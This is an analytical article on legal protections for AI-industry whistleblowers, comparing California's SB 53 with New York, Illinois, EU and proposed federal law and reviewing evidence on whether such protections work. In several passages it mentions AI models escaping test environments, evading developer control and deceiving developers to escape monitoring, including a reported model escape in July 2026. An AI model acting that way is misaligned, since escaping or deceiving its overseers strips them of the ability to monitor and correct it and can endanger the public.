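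It is not clear who asked for contractors to be removed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm to their business if insiders revealed proprietary information. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. A Senate committee released letters from supporters and opponents but withheld direct communications with Wiener, citing a legal exemption. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Neither fact shows that TechNet or Anthropic wanted contractors removed.

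Gandhi defended the compromise. He worried that protecting too many people might lead to more unfair use of the law against companies, and he took the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously. Yet Encode also endorsed Grassley's federal bill, which covers every employee and contractor. This suggests that Encode was willing to accept a narrow protection in SB 53 to pass the rest of the bill.

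SB 53 also improved on SB 1047 by protecting reports to managers and federal authorities, and by putting burden-of-proof rules that favour workers into the AI law itself. But it dropped the power to publish complaints. Whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the attorney general may share them with other parts of the state government or with federal officials. The attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

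### Who and what SB 53 protects

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown as companies have trained bigger models.

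The law's special protections apply to covered employees, whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by losing control of a model, and thefts of model weights that cause injury or loss of property. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition of covered employees to include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft. A narrower reading would include only a company's safety team, or only part of it. An employee may not find out which reading is right until after she has made her report and lost her job.

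A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if a catastrophic risk is the cause. This involves several conditions:

1. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
2. The harm must come from a single incident.
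3. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.
4. The result must be a danger to public health or safety. A model that could destroy $2 billion of data without endangering anybody might therefore not qualify.

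The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists, but the conditions can produce odd results. A flaw that might injure 51 people in one incident could qualify, but a flaw that would injure 200 people across five separate incidents, 40 in each, would not.

She may also report a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules. Section 1102.5 protects her colleagues too if they report such a violation, because it already covers any employee who reports a broken law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. LawAI considers these new reportable violations SB 53's major success. An employee can now tell the authorities that a large developer is ignoring its published safety framework or has concealed a critical safety incident.

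### Where to report, and what contracts can forbid

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. One complaint in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is that the law does not specify whether it means the state or the federal attorney general. This should cause little trouble. The law must mean the state attorney general, because it requires the attorney general to report to California's legislature, and reports to the federal attorney general are protected anyway as reports to a federal authority.

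Congress is less certain to count as a "federal authority", and Luskin and LawAI both question whether it does. The federal bill clearly protects reports to Congress, but perhaps not to every federal office. So if it passed, an employee in California who wanted protection under both laws might have to tell both a member of Congress and the state attorney general.

California's ban on restrictive contracts goes further than the federal bill. A frontier developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report under SB 53 or section 1102.5, even if it never enforces the contract. The federal bill would only stop a company from using such a contract to defeat an employee's claim. California's ban also fills the gap in section 1102.5, which does not mention contracts.

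But the ban would not have dealt with everything OpenAI did in 2024. It lets companies forbid public criticism, and the definition of a covered employee does not mention people who have already left. An employee who signs an exit agreement on her last day could argue that the company made the contract while she still worked there, but someone who receives the paperwork a week later would have a harder case.

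### Which duties apply only to large developers

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must obey the bans on retaliation and restrictive contracts. It must also inform covered employees of their rights, for example by posting a notice at work or writing to them once a year.

Only large developers have to provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. A safety warning can therefore reach the board without the employee having to do what Aschenbrenner did at OpenAI and send it there directly.

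LawAI found a gap between this channel and the law's ban on retaliation. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If the company discovered who she was, it might be able to punish her for a sincere report that did not meet the higher standard. The law does not forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters, and they could do so more easily if only a small safety team had access to the channel.

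Employees of large developers also have more kinds of violations to report. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers subjects such as the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models.

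### Proving retaliation and getting a remedy

The two-step burden of proof is the same as under California's general statute. The court may award legal fees to a covered employee who wins.

She may also get help long before the case ends. A court must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding this, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force even if the company appeals. It might return a fired engineer to work while her case continued, which would be especially valuable if her visa depended on her job. Under the federal bill, she might have to wait six months before she could go to court.

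SB 53 is less clear about final remedies. Luskin notes that it does not specify back pay, compensatory damages, or punitive damages. LawAI reads it as giving employees the remedies already available under the Labor Code. The statute supports this reading because it makes its remedies additional to those under other state laws. Luskin also notes that SB 53 permits agreements to arbitrate disputes, which the federal bill would override.

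A large developer that violates its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but the civil penalty for retaliating against the employee who reported the violation is at most $10,000. The employee can also sue, so retaliation could cost the company much more than that.

### Is the protection an illusion?

San Francisco Public Press published the harshest criticism of SB 53 in December 2025, in the article that called the law's protection an illusion. Parts of the criticism are right, but its most alarming claim is mostly wrong.

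SB 53 protects employees who report that their company's activities "pose" a danger, including one that has not yet harmed anyone. The article's comparison of whistleblower laws lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. It says that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require someone to have been hurt already, and it treats these as the incidents that employees may report. But the law uses critical safety incidents to define which employees it covers and what companies must disclose. When a reporter asked Wiener about this, he sounded unsure but said he thought employees could report "before or after" the harm, and the statute supports that reading.

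Luskin makes a similar mistake when she objects that harm should not have to occur before a concern is worth reporting. Her list of critical safety incidents leaves out the fourth kind, in which a model increases the risk of catastrophe by deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, whether or not anyone is injured.

Any employee may report a violation of SB 53's rules, so the critics overstate their case when they suggest that most employees get nothing from the law. But they are right that few employees can report a danger that breaks no law. Someone outside the safety team who discovers such a danger may have no protection, even if her evidence is good.

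They are also right about the threshold. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to know that a safety problem would do enough damage. Under the law, an employee does not have to prove that it will, but does need a reasonable basis for believing that it could. LawAI, which takes a more favourable view of SB 53 overall, also expects this requirement to discourage people from speaking up. New York, by contrast, protects reports of a serious danger to even one person.

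LawAI identifies another gap that the newspaper's critics mostly missed. SB 53 covers a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but not one that a person directs, however large. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose own tests show that users could have its model carry out devastating cyberattacks. An employee who warned about this danger might not be protected, because people would be directing the attacks. She could still report the company for misstating the test results if the misstatements also misrepresented its compliance with its safety framework.

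The law also excludes catastrophic risks from lawful federal government activity. Luskin compares this to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but damaged people's health. The exclusion could matter to employees who work on military uses of AI, because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

SB 53 does not count a fall in the value of shares towards its $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe. San Francisco Public Press seems to have misunderstood this provision, reporting that a whistleblower could not sue to recover losses from a fall in the company's share price after a disclosure. The law does not mention companies taking back vested equity. But it bans retaliation without limiting the ban to particular punishments, so a covered employee could argue that it prohibits a company from taking her equity because she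 made a report.

SB 53 therefore gives real protection to employees who report that a developer has violated the act, and much less to those who report a danger that breaks no law. Even when employees are well protected, their warnings may achieve little. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour.

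### Who supported SB 53 and who opposed it

Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed supporters including the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, the Parents Television and Media Council, and AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research. The Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none.

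This support was for the whole bill, and some of it predated the last amendments. The committee warned that groups might not have had time to update their positions. The committee's list of supporters includes Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers. Both later told San Francisco Public Press that they were disappointed or concerned by the narrower whistleblower provisions.

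Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. In its letter, it said that AI safety rules should ideally be federal but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached a consensus. It listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's main features and argued that common rules would keep competition from pushing developers to cut back their safety programmes. It also said that most of the requirements matched what it and several other companies already did. Complying would therefore probably cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor with weaker practices.

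Outright opponents of the bill included the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, these three groups objected to the whistleblower provisions even after the bill no longer covered contractors. They argued that California's existing law was robust and drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal acts, and that a separate standard for AI would cause confusion.

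The trade groups also claimed in their letter, incorrectly, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report safety violations or substantial dangers to the public. The act covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. The groups have a better point about confusion, since two colleagues who see the same danger may have different rights if only one works on safety. But legislators could have avoided this by protecting both, as New York does.

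### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to San Francisco Public Press, it has no whistleblower protection of its own and relies on the state's existing law. In September 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an early version of the bill as protecting employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature negotiated the final version after that.

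During those negotiations, OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, lobbied Hochul to bring the act closer to SB 53. City & State New York reported that she proposed replacing the whole text with language taken almost word for word from the California law. The act's sponsors resisted and kept some stronger accountability provisions.

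The act has no whistleblower provisions, but employees in New York lose little from this because the state's general whistleblower statute is broader than SB 53. New York Labor Law 740 protects workers who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers employees and contractors in any job or industry. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, but they usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going outside the company.

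Illinois has a frontier AI law, SB 315. METR (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the measures that this law and those of California, New York and the European Union together establish. New York's act seems to have no such protections, so we can't tell from METR's description what each law contains.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act, which covers workers in general, already protects good-faith warnings of substantial and specific dangers, so the engineer would not need SB 315 to protect her warning. SB 315 would still help because it would create new duties for developers, and an employee who reported a breach of them would be reporting a violation of state law.

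### The engineer under each state's law

The engineer warned her manager and a federal agency that a model under test could reach outside computers, and she knew of no law the company had broken. The table assumes she works in the state concerned and that its law governs her employment.

| Law | Is she covered? | Does her warning about the danger qualify? | How strong is her case? |
|---|---|---|---|
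| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | No, unless she reasonably believed the company was breaking a law | Weak |
| California, SB 53 | Only if her job involves the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if she reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic | Uncertain, even if she works on safety |
| New York, Labor Law 740 | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific | Fairly strong with good evidence |
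| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes, if she believed this in good faith | Fairly strong with good evidence |

All four laws cover reports to the people she told, so her case would depend mostly on what she reported. Under SB 53, a model that escapes its test environment would probably count as evading its developer's control. She would then have to explain how this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a way that also endangered the public. A log of the model contacting an outside server proves only that it escaped. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 could be alarming but still fall far short of the threshold.

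New York and Illinois set no such threshold, but she would still have to connect the danger to public health or safety. A model that can break into strangers' computers most directly threatens their property and privacy. Her case would be much stronger if the test environment were connected to systems that hospitals or power companies rely on, or if the model had shown that it could find and attack such systems by itself. The federal bill would be easier to satisfy because it also covers dangers to national security.

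In California, she might be better protected if she reports a broken rule rather than a danger. If her employer is a large developer, it must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Suppose the company promises in its framework to isolate models during testing but doesn't do so. Section 1102.5 would protect her report of the violation, regardless of her job or how much damage the model could do. She would have to read the framework first, because the statute protects her only if she had reasonable cause, when she made the report, to believe the company was breaking the law.

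### The European Union

The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider range of people than SB 53, including contractors, former workers, shareholders and volunteers as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it also covers whistleblowers' family members. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. The directive concerns breaches of EU law rather than dangers as such, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. Member states apply the directive through national law, so an engineer in a developer's Paris office could rely on French law if the company fired her for such a report, but her colleague in San Francisco would probably have to rely on California's.

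## What are the objections, and should protection extend to telling the public?

Few organisations have argued against protecting AI whistleblowers. In April 2025, when SB 53 contained only whistleblower provisions and a plan for a public computing cluster, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), listed no opponents. Two months later, Bullock and Arnold knew of no substantial industry pushback against the federal bill. Business groups opposed SB 53 once it also required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and most of their complaints were about those requirements.

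The clearest organised objection to the protections themselves appears in a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes. The committee also listed outright opponents of the bill, such as the Chamber of Progress, but not their reasons, so they may not have objected to the whistleblower provisions. The other objections come from individuals, and from supporters who want to limit the protections.

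### Leaks to rivals and foreign states

LawAI favours whistleblower laws, but its *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains why they could be dangerous. If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights by hiring an engineer who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability might also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

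SB 53 and the federal bill protect only reports inside the company and to the government, so an engineer who gave weights to a competitor would have no protection and could go to prison. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code sets a maximum of 10 years in prison for stealing a trade secret for someone else's commercial benefit, and 15 years and a $5 million fine for stealing one to benefit a foreign government.

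A secret could still leak from the government office that receives it. The trade groups raised this concern about another part of SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Hackers might be just as interested in whistleblowers' reports. The attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on, but this requirement doesn't prevent a break-in. Whistleblowers can reduce the damage by leaving out whatever an official doesn't need. The engineer who was fired for her warning could show an agency the log of the model contacting an outside server without sending the model's weights.

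### Trade-secret immunity and classified information

Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given some whistleblowers immunity from trade-secret claims. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy proposed this immunity in an amendment published by the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee. It protects people from both lawsuits and prosecution under federal and state trade-secret law, on three conditions:

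1. The person discloses the secret in confidence.
2. The recipient is a federal, state or local official, or a lawyer.
3. The only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

An employee who sues over retaliation may also give trade secrets to her lawyer and use them in court under seal, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts. If they don't, they cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a trade-secret case. Contractors and consultants have the same rights.

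The third condition is a problem for the engineer, who suspects a danger rather than a violation. The federal bill would forbid her employer to fire her for reporting it, but that is not immunity from a trade-secret lawsuit. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes letting AI whistleblowers share potential trade secrets with oversight bodies. Congress could do this by extending the 2016 immunity to every report the federal bill protects. The immunity mentions only trade-secret law, though, so a company might still sue an employee for breaking her NDA.

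How an employee obtained the information matters too. According to the text reproduced by Lexaris, the immunity does not authorise acts that other laws prohibit, such as accessing files without permission. An engineer who reports a log from her own tests is therefore much safer than one who breaks into a colleague's account to get it.

This limit also affects classified information. Disclosing such information to people who are not authorised to receive it can be a crime, even if it is not a trade secret. Several developers work with the Defense Department, so an employee could learn of a test result that is both classified and a trade secret. The immunity would protect her only from liability under trade-secret law. She would still need an authorised channel to an official with the right clearance. An ordinary regulator might not have that clearance, and a journalist almost certainly would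 not. Even if her company promised not to punish her for going to the press, the government could still prosecute her.

### False alarms and grievances

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written while legislators were considering the bill, warned that it could become a "layoff shield". An employee who expected to lose her job could report a danger, claim retaliation and get a court order that kept her employed for months. She would need little evidence for the order, and the company could not suspend it by appealing. The company might pay her to settle even a weak claim.

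A report would not protect an employee from every dismissal, however. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company punished her for a protected report. The version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed also let companies discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. But an employee who suspected that redundancies were coming could make a report before they were announced, then cite the timing as evidence of retaliation.

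The newsletter proposes keeping the protections but changing the rules for these orders. One proposal is to let a higher court review them quickly, which would limit the damage from weak claims with little harm to honest whistleblowers. Another is to make employees post a bond, money they could lose if the claim fails. That would also deter honest employees, who would have to find the money just after losing their salaries.

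The trade groups worried more about honest disagreement. They called the terms of SB 53's danger standard inherently subjective and noted that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. This is especially true of AI, where a sincere employee could report an experiment that most of her colleagues consider harmless. Luskin has the opposite complaint, that the standard demands more than a good-faith concern, unlike ordinary whistleblower law. Both may be right, because a vague standard can encourage confident people to make weak reports and discourage cautious people from making good ones.

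When an employee makes a mistaken report in confidence, the company usually has to do no more than investigate and explain. The harm would be much greater if an agency could halt a model's release because of such a report, so legislators who create that power should require the agency to check the evidence first. The employee's motives are a poor guide to whether she is right, since someone who resents being passed over for promotion may still have found a real security hole.

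### Frank discussion inside the company

Joshua Achiam feared that product teams would shut safety staff out of sensitive meetings if those staff could disclose company secrets to the public. But a product manager might be nearly as wary of a colleague who could go to the attorney general.

SB 53 may make this worse because, when a danger breaks no law, it protects only reports from employees who work on critical safety risks. A manager who wants to avoid such reports has a reason to keep those employees out of meetings. The federal bill would protect everyone in the meeting, so the manager would gain much less by excluding them.

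*More on SB 53* also warns that lawyers suing a large developer could use the quarterly briefings SB 53 requires for directors to argue that the board knew about a problem and ignored it. The newsletter predicts that companies will respond with defensive paperwork instead of better safety practices. It proposes sending reports to an audit or ethics committee, with only important matters going to the full board, and shielding the summaries from most lawsuits.

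It makes sense to keep a lawyer's advice about a report confidential. It would be harder to justify keeping the summaries out of court, because directors who may have to explain them there have a strong reason to act on a warning.

### Duplication of existing law

The trade groups also considered a separate law for AI unnecessary. Besides section 1102.5, they cited Labor Code section 6310, which covers reports of unsafe working conditions. But neither section protects warnings about dangers to the public that break no law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank protections are also generally tied to unlawful activity.

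The trade groups have a weak case against a law that protects such warnings as well as reports of violations, though they would have a good one if it protected only the reports.

### From the manager to the press

Protecting company secrets is a weak reason to punish an employee for reporting a concern to her manager, but a much stronger reason to punish her for taking it to a newspaper. Recipients further from the company are usually more independent, but reporting to them may expose its secrets to more people.

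| Recipient | Risk to secrets | Independence from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Very low | Very low, as the manager may be responsible for the problem |
| Anonymous internal channel | Low, though more staff may see the report | Limited, since the company chooses who investigates |
| Regulator | Moderate, depending on the agency's security | High, though political leaders may influence it |
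| Congress | Higher, because members, staff and committees may all see it | High, and Congress can also question the regulator |
| Press | Highest, since competitors and foreign states can read it too | High, though journalists may struggle to check technical claims |

A company can often fix a problem faster than anyone else. The engineer's manager, for example, could stop the test the same afternoon. SB 53's sponsors argued that an anonymous internal channel would encourage reports without involving the government. Employees could still go to the government if the company did not respond adequately. Amanda Askell said, in comments collected by Zvi, that Anthropic already had an anonymous hotline for concerns about its Responsible Scaling Policy.

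For reports to the government, LawAI recommends a designated office or hotline that can handle sensitive information securely. It thinks this would ease industry's concerns most if the law protected no other way of reporting to the government. But having only one protected channel would serve employees badly if the office were understaffed or too close to the industry. If the law also protected reports to Congress, an employee could at least report there that the office had ignored her.

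California's attorney general runs a general whistleblower hotline and must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during the initial review. But officials also need to understand the report and have the power to act on it. In January 2026, LawAI wrote that the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services needed specialised expertise to evaluate AI risks, and that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers.

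Employees seem to share these doubts. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative asked employees of frontier developers how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Every respondent answered "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All". A unanimous result is a bad sign, even though people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more sceptical than their colleagues.

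### Telling the public when other channels fail

The lack of a competent regulator is the best argument for the fourth principle in the right-to-warn letter, which would protect employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. If the engineer's manager ignored her and the agency had no power to intervene, protecting her for reporting to them would save her job but would not remove the danger.

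Juliette Powell, a New York University professor who has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that open letters from employees achieve little without support from the public and the press. She suggested that opinion articles, pressure on company boards or withholding investment might work better.

Jacob Hilton also wanted to protect public disclosure because developers make voluntary safety promises to the public, and the public cannot tell whether they keep them. He gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks. If the company gave staff too little time to carry out the plan properly, they might be able to report the problem only to the company itself.

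SB 53 has since weakened this example, because employees in California can now report a large developer for departing from its published framework. The fourth principle therefore matters most for dangers that arise from legal conduct and that no agency can stop.

The main argument against the fourth principle is that nobody can take back a public disclosure. Suppose an evaluator finds a way to make a model give reliable instructions for a biological weapon, and the company refuses to fix the flaw. She could prove her claim by publishing the method, but anyone who wanted such a weapon could then use the method too.

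Zvi also thinks the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage, and he prefers "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn". In his view, an employee who believes the stakes are high enough should break the rules and accept the consequences, and others can decide afterwards whether to soften them. He expects the prospect of punishment to discourage people from leaking secrets over minor concerns.

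But it would also silence people with serious concerns who could not withstand the punishment. Kokotajlo could risk about $2 million in equity, while a colleague whose visa depended on her job might have better evidence and feel unable to use it. Zvi opposes lawsuits and blacklisting, which reduces this problem somewhat. He also wants a regulator to receive such information in confidence, so that employees have less reason to go public. His disagreement with the letter's signatories is mainly about what to do while no adequate confidential process exists.

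A narrower rule could address some of the concerns on both sides by protecting employees who reveal a danger and how the company responded, but not those who publish technical details that would help someone copy or misuse the model. The engineer could then say publicly that her company, despite her warning, had kept testing a model that could reach outside computers, but she could not reveal how the model did it. A law could also make her wait a fixed time for an agency to respond before going public, so that she would not have to decide alone when the process had failed.

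Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers even this much. The Whistleblowing International Network's list of ideal requirements also mentions only disclosures made internally or to the government.

### Cash awards

The federal bill also leaves out cash awards, which a few federal laws offer to people who provide valuable information. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. They consider the SEC's programme highly successful.

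Awards could matter in AI because employees of leading developers have a lot to lose. Double back pay would not fully compensate an engineer if no other developer would hire her, and an employee with valuable equity has a financial reason to keep quiet about anything that might lower its price. An award could offset both the lost income and the incentive to stay quiet. A programme like the SEC's would not reward false reports, because it pays only when the information leads to successful enforcement.

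The prospect of a large payment could also damage trust inside a company. An employee might quietly collect evidence instead of warning her manager early, because a more serious violation could lead to a larger fine and award. Colleagues might become more guarded around safety staff, as Achiam feared, and companies could more easily dismiss a sincere warning as greed.

Awards modeled on the SEC's would also give nothing to engineers who report serious but legal dangers. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30% of the money it collects, and when a company has broken no law, there is no fine to share.

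Even for violations, the awards could be too small to persuade anyone to report. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, little more than half the reported median yearly pay of $557,000 for Anthropic's engineers. Legislators could raise the penalties or pay awards from public funds, but an official would then have to decide what a warning was worth when the disaster never happened.

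## Do whistleblower protections work?

A law against retaliation may lead more employees to report problems even though companies keep punishing them, or it may reduce retaliation without bringing any new dangers to light. Even when employees are safe from retaliation, their reports prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. Much of the evidence comes from research on corporate fraud, and it covers who reports problems much better than whether reports reduce harm.

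### Who detects corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept only those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. To exclude frivolous suits, they dropped cases that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the problem. The companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of these "frauds" may have been negligence or mistakes.

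Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 17% of the frauds they studied, or about 37. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. For Enron, the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, because its reporting started the scandal, and not Sherron Watkins, who is widely known as the Enron whistleblower. They could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and regulators, so 17% may be too low.

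This supports the claim that employees know things outsiders do not. Dyck and colleagues point out that employees pick up evidence of fraud in their normal work, while outside investigators have to look for it. But the sample includes only frauds that came to light, so the 17% doesn't measure how many employees knew about a fraud and stayed silent.

### Protection and rewards

LawAI calls a ban on retaliation an "efficient way of incentivizing whistleblowers to come forward". Dyck and colleagues could test a similar claim because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced whistleblower protection for employees of listed companies in 2002, partway through the period they studied. They found no evidence that the protection had any effect. Over the same years, auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24% after accounting standards gave them more responsibility, and the SEC's share rose from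 5% to 10%.

Supporters of whistleblower laws should take this result seriously, though the test was weak. The period studied ended about two years after the act passed, and frauds can take years to surface. Employees' share of exposed frauds can also fall while the number they expose rises. If auditors and regulators help raise the total from 100 to 130, employees could expose 20 instead of 17 and their share would still fall from 17% to about 15%. The protection was also weaker in practice than on paper, since the Labor Department at first dismissed most complaints, many of them from employees of subsidiaries.

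Financial rewards seem to have made a clearer difference. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers. Such cases are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of frauds in other industries, and the gap remained after they controlled for other differences between industries. Successful whistleblowers in the sample who used the act collected $46.7 million on average. An earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found that rewards did not increase frivolous suits.

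The healthcare comparison is still observational. Hospital staff may find fraud easier to recognise, for example because billing records are easy to check, and statistical controls may not fully account for that.

Rewards do not seem to make everyone bypass their managers either. According to *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 post from AIWI's campaign for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisations. That figure excludes people whose reports earned no award, who may have behaved differently.

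### What happens to people who report

In the fraud study, 82% of the employees who gave their names alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many said they would not blow the whistle again. That percentage is based on only roughly 20 people, since employees exposed about 37 frauds and stayed unnamed in 45% of those cases. It also relies on the employees' own accounts, and there is no comparison group to show whether legal protection made retaliation less common.

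Complaints to the Labor Department don't measure this well either. When the department dismisses a case because the employee worked for a subsidiary, it doesn't determine whether the company punished her for her report, and a settlement can also leave that question open. A drop in complaints could mean that companies are retaliating less or that employees have stopped expecting to win.

A more recent survey suggests that reporting channels can spread without managers becoming more welcoming. Insurance Journal (2024) described the survey, in which the accounting firm EY questioned 5,464 directors, managers and staff in 53 countries and territories. The number of organisations without a whistleblowing hotline had halved since 2022, as countries passed new laws and regulators ordered companies to provide safe ways to report. Yet 54% of respondents who had used such a channel said they had faced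 pressure not to. EY did not describe the pressure, which could have ranged from a colleague's advice to a threat of dismissal.

Whistleblowers who win in court may still not recover their careers. AIWI gives the example of Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla and won both legal cases he brought. He received about £10,000 and remains unemployed.

### Do reports reduce harm?

Dyck and colleagues found that a company's share price fell by about 20% on average in the two days around a fraud's disclosure. Investors had evidently learned something important, but the misconduct had already happened. Fear of exposure may also deter other executives from committing fraud, which could be the largest benefit. The study cannot measure this effect because its sample includes only frauds that were committed and exposed.

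AIWI's collection of cases from AI and large technology companies looks more directly at what reports achieved. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six of them about named people. In all six, the company changed something. Google ended its plan for a censored search engine in China after Jack Poulson resigned and campaigned against it. Microsoft made a smaller change, updating some safety features of its image generator after an engineer's complaints but never taking the product off the market.

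All six of AIWI's cases were successes, which is not a realistic success rate. AIWI supports whistleblowers and drew on public sources without contacting the companies, and a warning that changes nothing is less likely to make the news. The cases do show that a warning can matter, but they are much weaker evidence for legal protection. These people spoke up under the laws that already existed, and most suffered for it; only one of the six still works for the company concerned.

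### Why AI may be different

Individual employees are harder to identify in a large company, which is probably one reason so many in the fraud study could stay unnamed. At an AI developer, a warning may come from a team so small that its subject matter is enough to identify who wrote it. According to AIWI, xAI had two or three people in its safety organisation for most of 2025. AIWI also lists an anonymous disclosure from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. According to the disclosure, the team used it to work out which employees had access to leaked information. A company could use the same method to find out who had gone to a regulator.

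AI employees also have more to lose. Transformer noted that most OpenAI staff work at will and could forfeit large future payouts if the company fired them. At the median pay reported for Anthropic's engineers, equity is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. A ban on retaliation might eventually help a fired engineer recover some of that money, but until then she would be giving up far more than most workers do. If large rewards explain the healthcare result, a law that offers none could have less effect on engineers with large equity stakes than on other employees.

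An investigator can check a report of fraud against accounts and emails. But if an engineer warns that a model could help someone attack a power grid next year, there is no attack to investigate yet. If the company then fixes the flaw, nobody can tell whether the attack would have happened, so a warning that prevented one may look like a false alarm.

The official who receives the warning also has to understand it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, says that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise and that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. The state's Office of Emergency Services also had not released its official system for companies to report safety incidents when Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* appeared, after the law had taken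 effect. The office was relying on contact details on its website.

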